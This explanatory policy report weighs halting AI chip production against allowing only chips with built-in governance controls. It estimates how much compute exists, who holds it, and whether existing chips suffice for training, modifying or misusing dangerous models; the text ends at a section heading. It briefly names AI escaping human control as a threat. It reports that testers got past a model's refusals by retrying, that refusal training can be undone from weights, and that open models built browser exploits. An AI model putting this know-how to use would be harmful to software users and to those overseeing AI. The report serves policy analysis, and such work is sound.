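# Halting AI chip production or allowing only governance-enabled chips: what each would do to dangerous AI development

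## What would it mean to halt AI chip production or to allow only governed chips?

Compute governance is the use of control over AI hardware to influence which AI systems people build and run. Two such proposals target the supply of new chips. A production halt would stop the manufacture of AI chips, while a governed-chip rule would allow manufacture only of chips with built-in features that report or restrict where and how they run. Supporters hope these measures would delay or prevent AI systems capable of mass harm, for example by helping someone design a biological weapon, attacking critical infrastructure, or escaping human control. Neither measure would affect the chips already in data centers, and much of the disagreement is about what people can do with those.

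### AI chips and the work they do

An AI chip is a processor built mainly to train or run AI models. Most of the arithmetic in AI can run in parallel, and AI chips perform very many operations at once, so they are far more effective at this work than an ordinary computer's general-purpose processor. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip first developed for drawing images, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The other large designers in *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, are Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

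A law on AI chips would have to define them. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a set of AI predictions, counts a chip as an AI chip if its "total processing performance" is at least 4,000 and its performance per unit of area is also high enough. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, scores about 15,800. The A100, Nvidia's best chip in 2021, is just above the threshold. A high threshold would let companies keep making gaming chips, which can do some AI work in large enough numbers, while a low one would cover many consumer electronics.

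The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes several stages at which developers use AI chips. Pre-training is the first part of training and uses the most compute (computing capacity). The model processes billions or trillions of examples and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the examples well. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the model with further examples from a particular field or with rewards for good answers. It needs a moderate amount of compute and a lot of human labour. Inference is running the finished model, which happens every time someone asks a chatbot a question.

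Producing one answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but models produce a great many answers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) judged in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that inference already took up most AI compute. The balance has since shifted further from pre-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

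A rule aimed at one stage, such as training, can miss the others. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats the abilities to restrict training, post-training and inference as separate capacities, each of which a government may or may not have. The paper notes that if a dangerous model already exists, limits on training come too late and the authorities have to deal with inference.

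### Counting compute

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Engineers measure a training run by its total FLOP and a chip by the FLOP it can perform per second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of the figures that appear in proposed rules, with a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP for a single training run and a threshold of 10^20 FLOP per second at which a cluster of chips would attract scrutiny. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

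An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, the reference speed in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). At that rate, one chip would need about 1,600 years to complete 10^26 operations, and a cluster of 20,000 would need 29 days. Real runs take longer because chips seldom sustain their specified speed.

Because chips differ, analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e). They divide a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiply by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. The unit ignores memory, how fast data reaches the processor, and software quality, all of which can matter a great deal for a particular job. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the bottleneck. It is less accurate for inference.

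The stock of compute is all the chips that exist at a given moment, and the flow is what factories add in a given period. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts cumulative sales at roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, with perhaps 16 million of them in operation. Most of that compute was new, because recent years make up most of the total when sales grow fast. If sales doubled every year for four years, for example, the last two years would supply 12 of every 15 chips ever sold. On the day a production halt began, the flow would drop to zero and the stock would stay the same. If the halt had begun two years earlier, that stock would have been far smaller.

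### The two options beside other policies

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis call the first option a Chip Production Moratorium, a worldwide pause in producing new AI compute. They argue that governments could police it more easily than most AI agreements. There are only dozens of advanced chip factories, and they are expensive and fragile. Rival states could each confirm from satellite images and electricity use that a plant had stopped, without having to work out what any particular chip was computing.

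Sastry and colleagues discuss a milder measure than a halt, an annual quota that would legally limit how much AI compute the industry may produce. A halt sets that limit at zero. They also consider a "compute reserve", in which governments would buy up the leading chips and release them to the market at a chosen pace. They note that a reserve would slow AI progress without reversing it, because it would not change access to existing compute and would affect data and algorithms only indirectly. A halt would have the same limitations.

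The second option would require every new chip to be governed but leave the number of chips to the market. A governed chip has hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs) that its owner cannot easily disable, such as a feature that confirms the chip's location or one that stops it from working without a current licence. Total compute would keep growing, but all of the growth would come from governed chips. Inspectors would also have a harder job than under a halt. They would have to establish that the controls in each new design work as specified and contain no back door, whereas a closed factory is visible from outside.

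Public debate often runs both options together with three other policies.

| Measure | What it restricts | New AI chips | Chips already in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production halt | Manufacture | Production stops | No change |
| Governed chips only | Chip design | Production continues, with controls built in | No change |
| Export controls | Who may buy | Production continues, for fewer buyers | No change, except on resale abroad |
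| Training limits | What people may run | Production continues | Limits apply, if someone can check |
| Data center moratorium | What people may build | Production continues, with fewer places to install chips | No change |

Export controls have been in use longer than the other measures. In October 2022 the United States barred the sale of the most AI-relevant chips to Chinese organisations, and it revised the rules a year later. These controls redirect chips to other buyers and do not necessarily reduce the number that factories make.

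Training limits apply to a particular computation, whatever hardware it runs on. The 10^25 FLOP ceiling would be one such limit. A 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 FLOP but did not cap them. Training limits are the only measure in the table that covers chips already sold, and they work only to the extent that authorities can find out how those chips are being used.

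Data center moratoriums have lately drawn the most political attention in the United States. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) describes a bill from Democratic representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and a November 2026 call by Republican senator Josh Hawley for a temporary legal pause on building, approving or expanding data centers. News From The States' *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that leading House Democrats called for a national moratorium on new AI data centers later that month. Much of the local anger is about electricity bills, pollution and noise. A national pause on data center construction would leave chip factories running, and their chips could go into existing data centers or to other countries.

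Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine several of these measures, including production caps, export controls, a registry of chips, and limits enforced by the hardware itself. They compare the technical, tracking and legal parts to the legs of a tripod, which falls if one is missing. On that view, a production halt would fail if there were no way to track or control existing chips.

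### Why regulators look to hardware

Building AI systems takes data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern, for four reasons. Large clusters are detectable because 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts and the biggest data centers cover several football fields. Chips are excludable because whoever holds one can keep others from using it, and two people cannot use the same capacity at once. They are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and look up their speed. Finally, a handful of companies dominate the main steps of chip manufacturing. Data and algorithms have none of these properties to the same degree. Once someone publishes an algorithm, anyone can copy it, and the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s.

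They argue for acting before anyone deploys a model because a finished model needs little hardware. A developer may use tens of thousands of chips to train it, but a copy can run on a few, and thieves or careless owners can spread copies around the world. Authorities therefore have a better chance of controlling the training than of finding every copy afterwards. This is a strong argument for limiting training, but it also means that any policy that acts only on new chips has a weakness, because many people already have the few chips needed to run a copied model.

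Sastry and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. An operator can hide a data center underground or inside another industrial site. Satellite images can show a building but not what runs in it. Some specialised models may be dangerous despite using little compute, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for any given capability.

### The question MIRI posed

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, founded in 2000. For most of its history it did technical research on how to make advanced AI safe. In 2023 it turned towards policy and public communication because it believed the field was on course to build superhuman AI without knowing how to control it. In May 2025 two members of its governance team published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), which catalogues about 400 open research questions.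 Barnett and Scher write as advocates who consider human extinction a likely result of the present course and favour an internationally enforced "Halt" on frontier AI, meaning systems at or near the leading edge of capability.

Their Halt is much broader than a halt in chip production. It would cover dangerous training, post-training and deployment everywhere, for years or decades, and control over chips is one of the tools that might enforce it. As part of asking how viable compute governance is for this purpose, they ask how much impact it would have to stop producing new compute or to shift production to chips with governance controls. They warn that existing chips "may be sufficient for various activities of concern", which would make both measures less useful. The warning carries some weight because it comes from people who want AI development stopped. They don't estimate how many chips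 would be sufficient, or for which activities.

Two months later Barnett and Scher, now with Abecassis, proposed the Chip Production Moratorium on the more hopeful premise that the hardware needed for dangerous AI may not exist yet. They expected AI compute to grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, and suggested that a prompt moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without rules for existing chips. They gave no calculation to support the estimate of decades, and their premise becomes less plausible with every quarter of chip sales. The two positions are compatible only if they concern different activities. Existing chips might be enough to misuse a model that anyone can download but too few to train a system far beyond today's best.

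### Three quantities

The effect of either option depends first on how much compute already exists and who holds it. The world total is a poor guide to how much one company, government or criminal group could assemble.

The effect also depends on how much compute each dangerous activity needs, whether that is pre-training a leading model, post-training an existing one to remove its safeguards, or running many copies of a model to automate research. A stock of chips too small for one of these activities may be ample for another.

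The third quantity is how fast those needs fall as methods improve. Suppose that an activity requires eight times the compute an actor has, and that algorithmic progress halves the requirement every year. With no new chips, the actor would have enough compute in three years. If it could also double its stock of chips every year, the gap would shrink fourfold annually and close in a year and a half. In this hypothetical case, a production halt delays the actor by eighteen months. The halt would cause no delay if the actor already had enough chips when it began, and a much longer delay if the requirement fell slowly. Barnett and Scher add that researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so a shortage of chips might slow the fall in requirements, or it might push researchers to look harder for savings.

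## How much AI compute already exists, and how long would it last?

Chip companies seldom disclose how many AI chips they sell, so estimates of the world's compute start from their revenue. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter ($111 billion in the nine months to October 2025), and its executives say roughly what share comes from each chip model. Epoch AI divides each model's revenue by an average price, estimated from press reports and analysts' figures, and publishes the quarterly results in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia sold an estimated 541,000 B300s, then its newest chip, at about $43,000 each. A B300 performs about 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100, so B300 sales added nearly 1.4 million H100e in three months.

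Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Blackwell chips are much faster than Hopper chips, so if Huang's round numbers are right, the model's estimate of Nvidia's compute is too low by a little under a million H100e.

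Google designs its TPUs but buys them from Broadcom, so Epoch AI bases its TPU estimate on Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom earned about $13 billion from custom AI chips in 2025, and Google probably paid about $12 billion of that. To estimate the price per chip, Epoch AI adds up the cost of the parts and assumes Broadcom's margin is around 60%, so a chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,500. For Huawei, Epoch AI relies on outside analysts.

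The weakest estimates are for Amazon. In January 2026 Epoch AI inferred from evidence about data centers that Amazon had 2.5 million of its Trainium2 chips. A month later Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. A Trainium2 has about two-thirds the speed of an H100, so the estimate was too high by about 700,000 H100e, or less than 4% of the world total. Most of the 90% confidence intervals for individual chips and quarters span a factor of about two. The world total should be more reliable because some of the errors cancel out, though a wrong price for Nvidia's main product would shift the total.

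These estimates add up to roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave an earlier total of just over 15 million, which predates the figures for the last months of the year. The chips in that smaller total would draw more than 10 gigawatts at full power, about twice the average consumption of New York City. Servers, cooling and other equipment roughly double the demand.

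The estimate that 16 million H100e were in operation assumes that a chip takes three months to go from sale to use. Epoch AI estimates 12 million if the delay is six months. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale well before the chip reaches the company that will run it.

### A baseline for the end of 2026

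The stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, after growing sixfold in 2023. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 were about 4 million H100e. If sales kept growing at the same rate, they would reach 10 million in the last quarter of 2026 and total about 29 million for the year. This would bring cumulative sales to about 50 million H100e by the end of 2026, with about 40 million in operation if installation still takes three months.

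This baseline is an extrapolation. If quarterly sales only doubled over the year, the total would be about 45 million, and if they tripled, it would be 53 million. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between product generations. Nvidia had not booked any sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July. By contrast, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in one quarter of 2026 to about 2 million H100e.

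H100-equivalents also understate growth in the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by calling a model many times. This work depends heavily on memory and the links between chips, and newer chips have improved in both. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compares chips on how well they run agents and finds that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year when compute measured by arithmetic speed grew 2.6-fold.

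At 10 million H100e a quarter, each month of delay before a halt would add more than 3 million H100e to the stock. That is about as much as the whole industry had sold in total by mid-2024.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

The American companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone had about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad. Customs records, which track where chips go rather than who owns them, suggest that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

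This concentration would help a government register or restrict existing chips, since it could reach most of the compute through a few large companies. The remaining 29% still amounted to nearly 6 million H100e at the end of 2025. Even 20,000 H100e, a thousandth of the world's stock at that date, would be enough in principle for a 10^26 FLOP training run in about a month.

Chip ownership is a poor guide to who trains the leading models. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips and rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to companies that own enormous numbers of chips, but they share those chips with other divisions and, at Google, with outside customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore separately estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference.

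| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five together used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million in operation. OpenAI's figure is based on the electrical capacity it has disclosed, which grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders can only guess how the parent companies divide their chips. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, and in mid-2025 it used roughly half of its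 compute to choose which posts and ads people see.

Most of the world's AI compute therefore goes to uses other than building or running the leading developers' models. Epoch AI thinks smaller language-model companies and people running open-weight models (which anyone can download) use some of it. Other users generate images and video, recommend products, or work on biology and robotics.

Much of this capacity could change hands. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. A production halt would fix the total supply of chips but not each developer's share. OpenAI used only about a ninth of the operating stock at the end of 2025, so it could have grown several-fold by outbidding other users. Such growth would be expensive, since by May 2026 hourly GPU rental prices had already risen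 about 30% that year. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for model output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

### How quickly the stock would shrink

Chips leave service when they break or are no longer worth running. Epoch AI assumes a typical life of three to six years and doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals. The omission makes little difference while sales grow quickly, but it would matter much more after a halt, when no new chips would offset the losses.

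A chip's service life is disputed, partly for accounting reasons. A company that spreads the cost of a $25,000 chip over three years records an expense of about $8,300 a year. Spreading it over six years lowers the annual expense to about $4,200, which makes reported profits higher. Neither schedule is evidence of how long the chip will work. Nvidia began shipping the H100 in late 2022, so nobody has yet seen how a large fleet of H100s performs after six or eight years.

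About 60% of the compute sold by the end of 2026 would have been sold that year, and another 27% in 2025. Based on the chips' ages, the table shows roughly how much would remain if production stopped at the end of 2026 and every chip lasted exactly three years or exactly six.

| End of year | Share left, three-year life | Share left, six-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 86% | 100% |
| 2028 | 59% | 99% |
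| 2029 | 0% | 97% |
| 2030 | 0% | 86% |
| 2031 | 0% | 59% |
| 2032 | 0% | 0% |

In practice some chips would fail early and others would last much longer, so the decline would be more gradual. If 5% of the remaining chips failed each year, 77% would be left after five years, compared with 59% at a 10% failure rate and 33% at 20%. These rates are hypothetical. The assumed lifespan of three to six years can't replace a measured one because it reflects both physical failure and owners' decisions to upgrade.

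Those decisions would change under a halt. Owners now have good reason to discard working chips, because electricity and data center space are scarce and newer chips make better use of both. By Epoch AI's figures, an A100 needs about 1,270 watts for each H100e of compute it provides, an H100 needs 700 and a B200 about 475. An owner who replaces A100s with B200s gets about 2.7 times as much compute from the same chip power. If nobody could buy new chips, owners would probably run their old ones until they broke.

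Scarcity would also make repairs more worthwhile. Owners could take working parts from broken servers or run chips at lower power to reduce wear, although repairs would become harder as spare parts ran out. The six-year column is therefore a better guide to a halt than the three-year one, and may still underestimate how long chips would last. A government that relied on wear alone to remove dangerous capacity would probably wait most of a decade, and would see little decline in the first few years.

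Under a governed-chip rule, unlike a halt, owners could still buy better chips, with controls built in, so they would keep replacing their ungoverned ones. But the replaced chips can still work. Unless the rule required owners to destroy or surrender them, some would go to second-hand buyers, who might be harder for the authorities to find than Google or Microsoft.

### What the count leaves out

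Epoch AI's totals cover the main AI chips of the largest designers. Other designers probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI compute, or at most about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own MTIA chips, but most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Intel aimed to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi3 chips in 2025, each with roughly the rated performance of an H100, but probably fell short. Microsoft, Cerebras and Groq also make AI chips. A rule that covered only Nvidia and Google chips would miss all of these, and many of them can do serious work with large models, though some designs suit inference much better than training.

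Older chips add little to the total. Nvidia sold about 900,000 A100s in 2022 and 2023, equal to only 280,000 H100e, or 1.4% of the stock at the end of 2025. The sales data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, late 2022 for Google and 2024 for most others. Earlier A100s and their predecessors probably add no more than another percent or two. Old chips are poor value for training a leading model because they use so much power for each operation. But a small group with a few hundred of them could still run or modify existing models, however little old chips add to the world total.

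Gaming GPUs are the largest uncertainty. Nvidia earned about $200 billion from data centers in 2025, close to 90% of its revenue, which leaves a little over $20 billion for gaming, professional and automotive chips. At the B200's price of about $15,000 per H100e, that would buy around 1.5 million H100e a year. The figure could be several times higher because gaming chips usually provide more arithmetic per dollar than data center chips, and people also own many millions of cards from earlier years. In theory, the world's gaming GPUs could add up to a substantial fraction of the AI chip stock.

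Gaming cards are much less useful for large AI models than their combined computing power suggests. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Thirteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can hold it. It would take 42 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each, and they would spend much of their time waiting for data because the connections between them are slow. Training also requires chips to exchange data frequently, so millions of cards in separate homes are a poor substitute for a data center. A single good card can still run or modify a small model, and a few dozen in one room can do more. Epoch AI considers the combined contribution of ordinary computer processors insignificant.

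## Are existing chips enough for the activities that cause concern?

Running a copied AI model takes a handful of chips, while the largest automated research programmes that forecasters describe would take millions. Training a new model or modifying an existing one falls in between. Comparing these needs with the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 is cautious, since the total may reach 50 million by the end of 2026.

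### Training a new frontier model

Suppose a developer has 200,000 H100e, or 1% of the compute sold by the end of 2025. If each chip sustained half the H100's peak 8-bit speed of 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the cluster would perform:

200,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.5 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP

The largest training run for which Epoch AI has an estimate used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The hypothetical developer could match that run in a month, or complete one three times as large in 90 days.

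Half of peak speed is optimistic. AI 2027 assumes that developers achieve 30% to 40% of peak speed, and it measures that peak in 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs at half its 8-bit speed. At 40% of the 16-bit peak, the same chips would perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, still slightly more than training Grok 4 required.

Developers rarely publish these figures, and some have probably completed larger runs since. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest run of late 2026 would use around 5 × 10^27 FLOP. It would occupy 650,000 H100e, about 3% of the end-2025 stock, for 90 days.

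At least one data center is already big enough for such a run. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was equivalent to 80,000 H100s. By December 2025, one site could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, more than 20 times a month (Lee 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). Companies are also training the next generation of models on chips they already have. SpaceX disclosed in a May 2026 stock-market filing, quoted by Willison (2026), that it was training Grok 5 at its Colossus II data center.

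Strong models do not have to be that large. V4-Pro, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, is one of the best open-weight models of 2026. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives enough detail to estimate the model's pre-training compute. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and it uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for each token. Training takes about six operations per active weight for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the weights. The total is therefore 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or roughly 10^25 FLOP, a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4.

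At half of peak speed, 1,300 H100s could perform that many operations in 90 days. The real number was probably higher, because DeepSeek's previous model, V3, was smaller and still needed about that many. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) cites the company's figure of 2.788 million chip-hours for training V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. That equals about 1,300 chips running for 90 days. Even 4,000 chips would be only 0.02% of the end-2025 stock.

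Developers with modest compute have stayed close to the leaders in capability. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general measure of capability. The Chinese developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) makes some of the most capable open-weight models, yet according to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in a single year as Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, spent together.

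Developing a model takes more compute than the final training run alone, because researchers also run experiments, test designs at small scale and abandon failed attempts. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to this kind of work rather than final runs. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers. If the same split held at the end of that year, the company had around 870,000 H100e for research and training, or 4% of the stock. A developer that follows the leaders probably needs less, because it can copy methods that others have already tested.

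Existing chips are enough to train models like today's best, and the whole end-2025 stock could in principle support about 30 runs of 5 × 10^27 FLOP at once. A production halt would make chips scarcer and more expensive, which would exclude some developers, but it would not prevent such training, because the companies that cause the most concern about frontier training already have the hardware.

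### Modifying a model that already exists

Someone who wants a dangerous capability can start from a model another developer has already trained. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it made by training its V3 model further with rewards for correct answers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) puts the compute cost of that reinforcement-learning stage at about $294,000. At $2 per chip-hour, this would pay for 147,000 hours, or 200 chips for a month. That is about 5% of the chip time used to train V3 originally, and the resulting model came close to OpenAI's best on some tests.

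Post-training can require much more compute when the aim is to advance the frontier. AI 2027 estimates that OpenAI's reinforcement learning in 2024 took the equivalent of 100,000 H100s running for two and a half months. That is 500 times as many chips as in the R1 example, for more than twice as long, but only 0.5% of the stock at the end of 2025.

Memory also limits who can do this work. With common methods, adjusting every weight in a model takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight. V4-Pro would need 26 terabytes, the combined memory of about 320 H100s. Lighter methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones, so they need little more memory than running the model does. The work does not require Nvidia's chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes full post-training of the DeepSeek-V4 models on a Huawei Ascend system.

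A person who only wants a model to stop refusing harmful requests has an easier task. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that anyone with a model's weights can often easily undo the training that makes it refuse. AISI's testers did not have to do this when they tested how well V4-Pro could carry out cyberattacks. The model occasionally refused a task, mostly one involving reverse engineering, and the testers got past these refusals by trying again a few times.

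### Why running a model takes so little hardware

Like Sastry and colleagues, Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) for controlling training because a finished model takes so little hardware to run. He says that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while running it takes only a few.

Training a model takes far more computation than using it for one task. Generating a token takes about two operations per active weight, while training on one takes about six. V4-Pro's pre-training therefore took as many operations as generating 100 trillion tokens. AISI allows a model up to 100 million tokens, a millionth of that number, for each attempt at its longest cyberattack tests. A developer also needs many chips at once because it must finish training within months to have a competitive product, whereas a user with one task can use fewer chips and wait longer.

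The minimum number of chips needed to run a large model depends more on memory than on speed. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. According to its model card, *Kimi K3*, it stores them in a 4-bit format, or half a byte each, so they take up about 1.4 terabytes. Eighteen H100s could barely hold them, and three ordinary servers with eight H100s each would leave room for the model's working memory. Those 24 chips are about one millionth of the end-2025 stock.

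Smaller models can run on older and slower equipment. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports running V4-Flash, which has 284 billion weights, on a single server with four AMD MI250s, a chip from 2021. With 64 users at once, the server generated about 1,300 tokens per second, or 115 million a day. AMD rates the MI250 at 362 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the four together count as less than one H100e, an amount that a government measuring only total computing power would hardly notice.

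The finished weights are also easy to move. Barnett estimates that the weights of the top open models take up around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A one-gigabit-per-second internet connection could transfer that in a little over two hours. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that in July 2026 Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, under a licence that lets developers modify the model and run it on their own machines. The company cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

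Even a developer that never publishes a model may be unable to prove that it has deleted every copy. Barnett points out that ordinary training creates many copies, because developers hold the weights on many chips at once and save checkpoints as they go. Tamper-proof logs would help, but someone might still extract the weights by measuring a chip's power use or other physical signals, which would be easier for the developer than for an outsider. An inspector can watch workers destroy a chip, but no known method can show that every copy of a file is gone, so Barnett considers verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

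If only a small group had received a dangerous model, the authorities might be able to stop it from spreading further, though they could not be sure they had succeeded. If the developer had released it publicly, Barnett thinks it could become effectively impossible to prevent people from running it. Neither supply measure would reduce the number of copies or of old chips that can run them.

### Cyberattacks

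AISI's tests give some idea of what people can do with downloadable models. One test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, a downloadable model Z.ai released in June 2026, got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier. On a separate set of 70 shorter tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

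At the developers' advertised prices, attempting one of these attacks with a run of 100 million tokens would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. However, the simulated networks are easier targets than many real ones because no defenders respond to an attack and setting off an alert carries no penalty.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a more realistic test from October 2026. Software developers sometimes publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the fix to work out the flaw. GLM-5.3, a newer model from Z.ai, used published fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks that needed only one click from the victim. It succeeded for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. At $2 per chip-hour, $1,000 would rent an eight-chip server for about two and a half days.

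Closed models remain ahead of open-weight ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but found it significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

The best evidence that existing chips are enough to create worrying abilities is Claude Mythos Preview, one of those closed models. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld it from the public because of a large increase in its hacking ability, and instead gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI combined the public test results and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. The improvement was clearer for exploiting software flaws than for finding them.

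At the end of 2025, Anthropic was using about 1.2 million H100e, or 6% of the stock, for all its research, training and customers. Mythos Preview appeared less than four months later, so its training probably needed only a fraction of that 6%. A production halt in April 2026 would have come too late to prevent it, and one at the end of 2026 would leave Anthropic and its competitors with enough chips to train more models like it.

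Anthropic can still limit what customers do with its models because it controls the weights. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5, which has similar abilities to its strongest model, Mythos 5, except on requests that trigger Fable 5's safety classifiers. On those requests, Anthropic reports scores similar to those of an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8. These protections would do little to stop someone who stole the weights or used an equally capable open-weight model. Open-weight models have recently trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months, but AISI warns that this gap does not show whether their developers can match the jump that Mythos Preview made.

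The ability to attack does not always lead to harm. In polls from June and September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident since Fable 5 came out. A poll of individuals could easily miss attacks on companies or governments, and three months is a short time. Still, the result suggests that a shortage of chips is not the only limit on attackers. They also need targets, money and a way to avoid arrest, and defenders can use the same models to fix flaws.

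### Biological weapons

Helping someone make a biological weapon would probably take even less compute than a cyberattack. A person asking for advice may exchange a few thousand tokens with a model at a time, while a hacking agent can use millions trying one approach after another. A user who went through a million tokens a day for a year would use about as many as the AMD server that ran V4-Flash produces in three days.

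The advice might still not be good enough to help someone build a weapon. AISI's comparison of open and closed models covers only cyberattacks, and the institute cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities. Making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill, which a chatbot cannot supply. Barnett and Scher argue that the open release of highly capable models would drastically increase the danger, because biological weapons seem much easier to build than to defend against. Critics can reasonably ask for evidence that a model helps a novice more than books and search engines do. But if such a model exists now or appears later, a shortage of chips will not prevent its misuse.

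Developers can also build specialised models, such as those that design proteins, with far less compute than a general model requires. Limiting the total chip supply would therefore have little effect on these models.

### Many copies working as AI researchers

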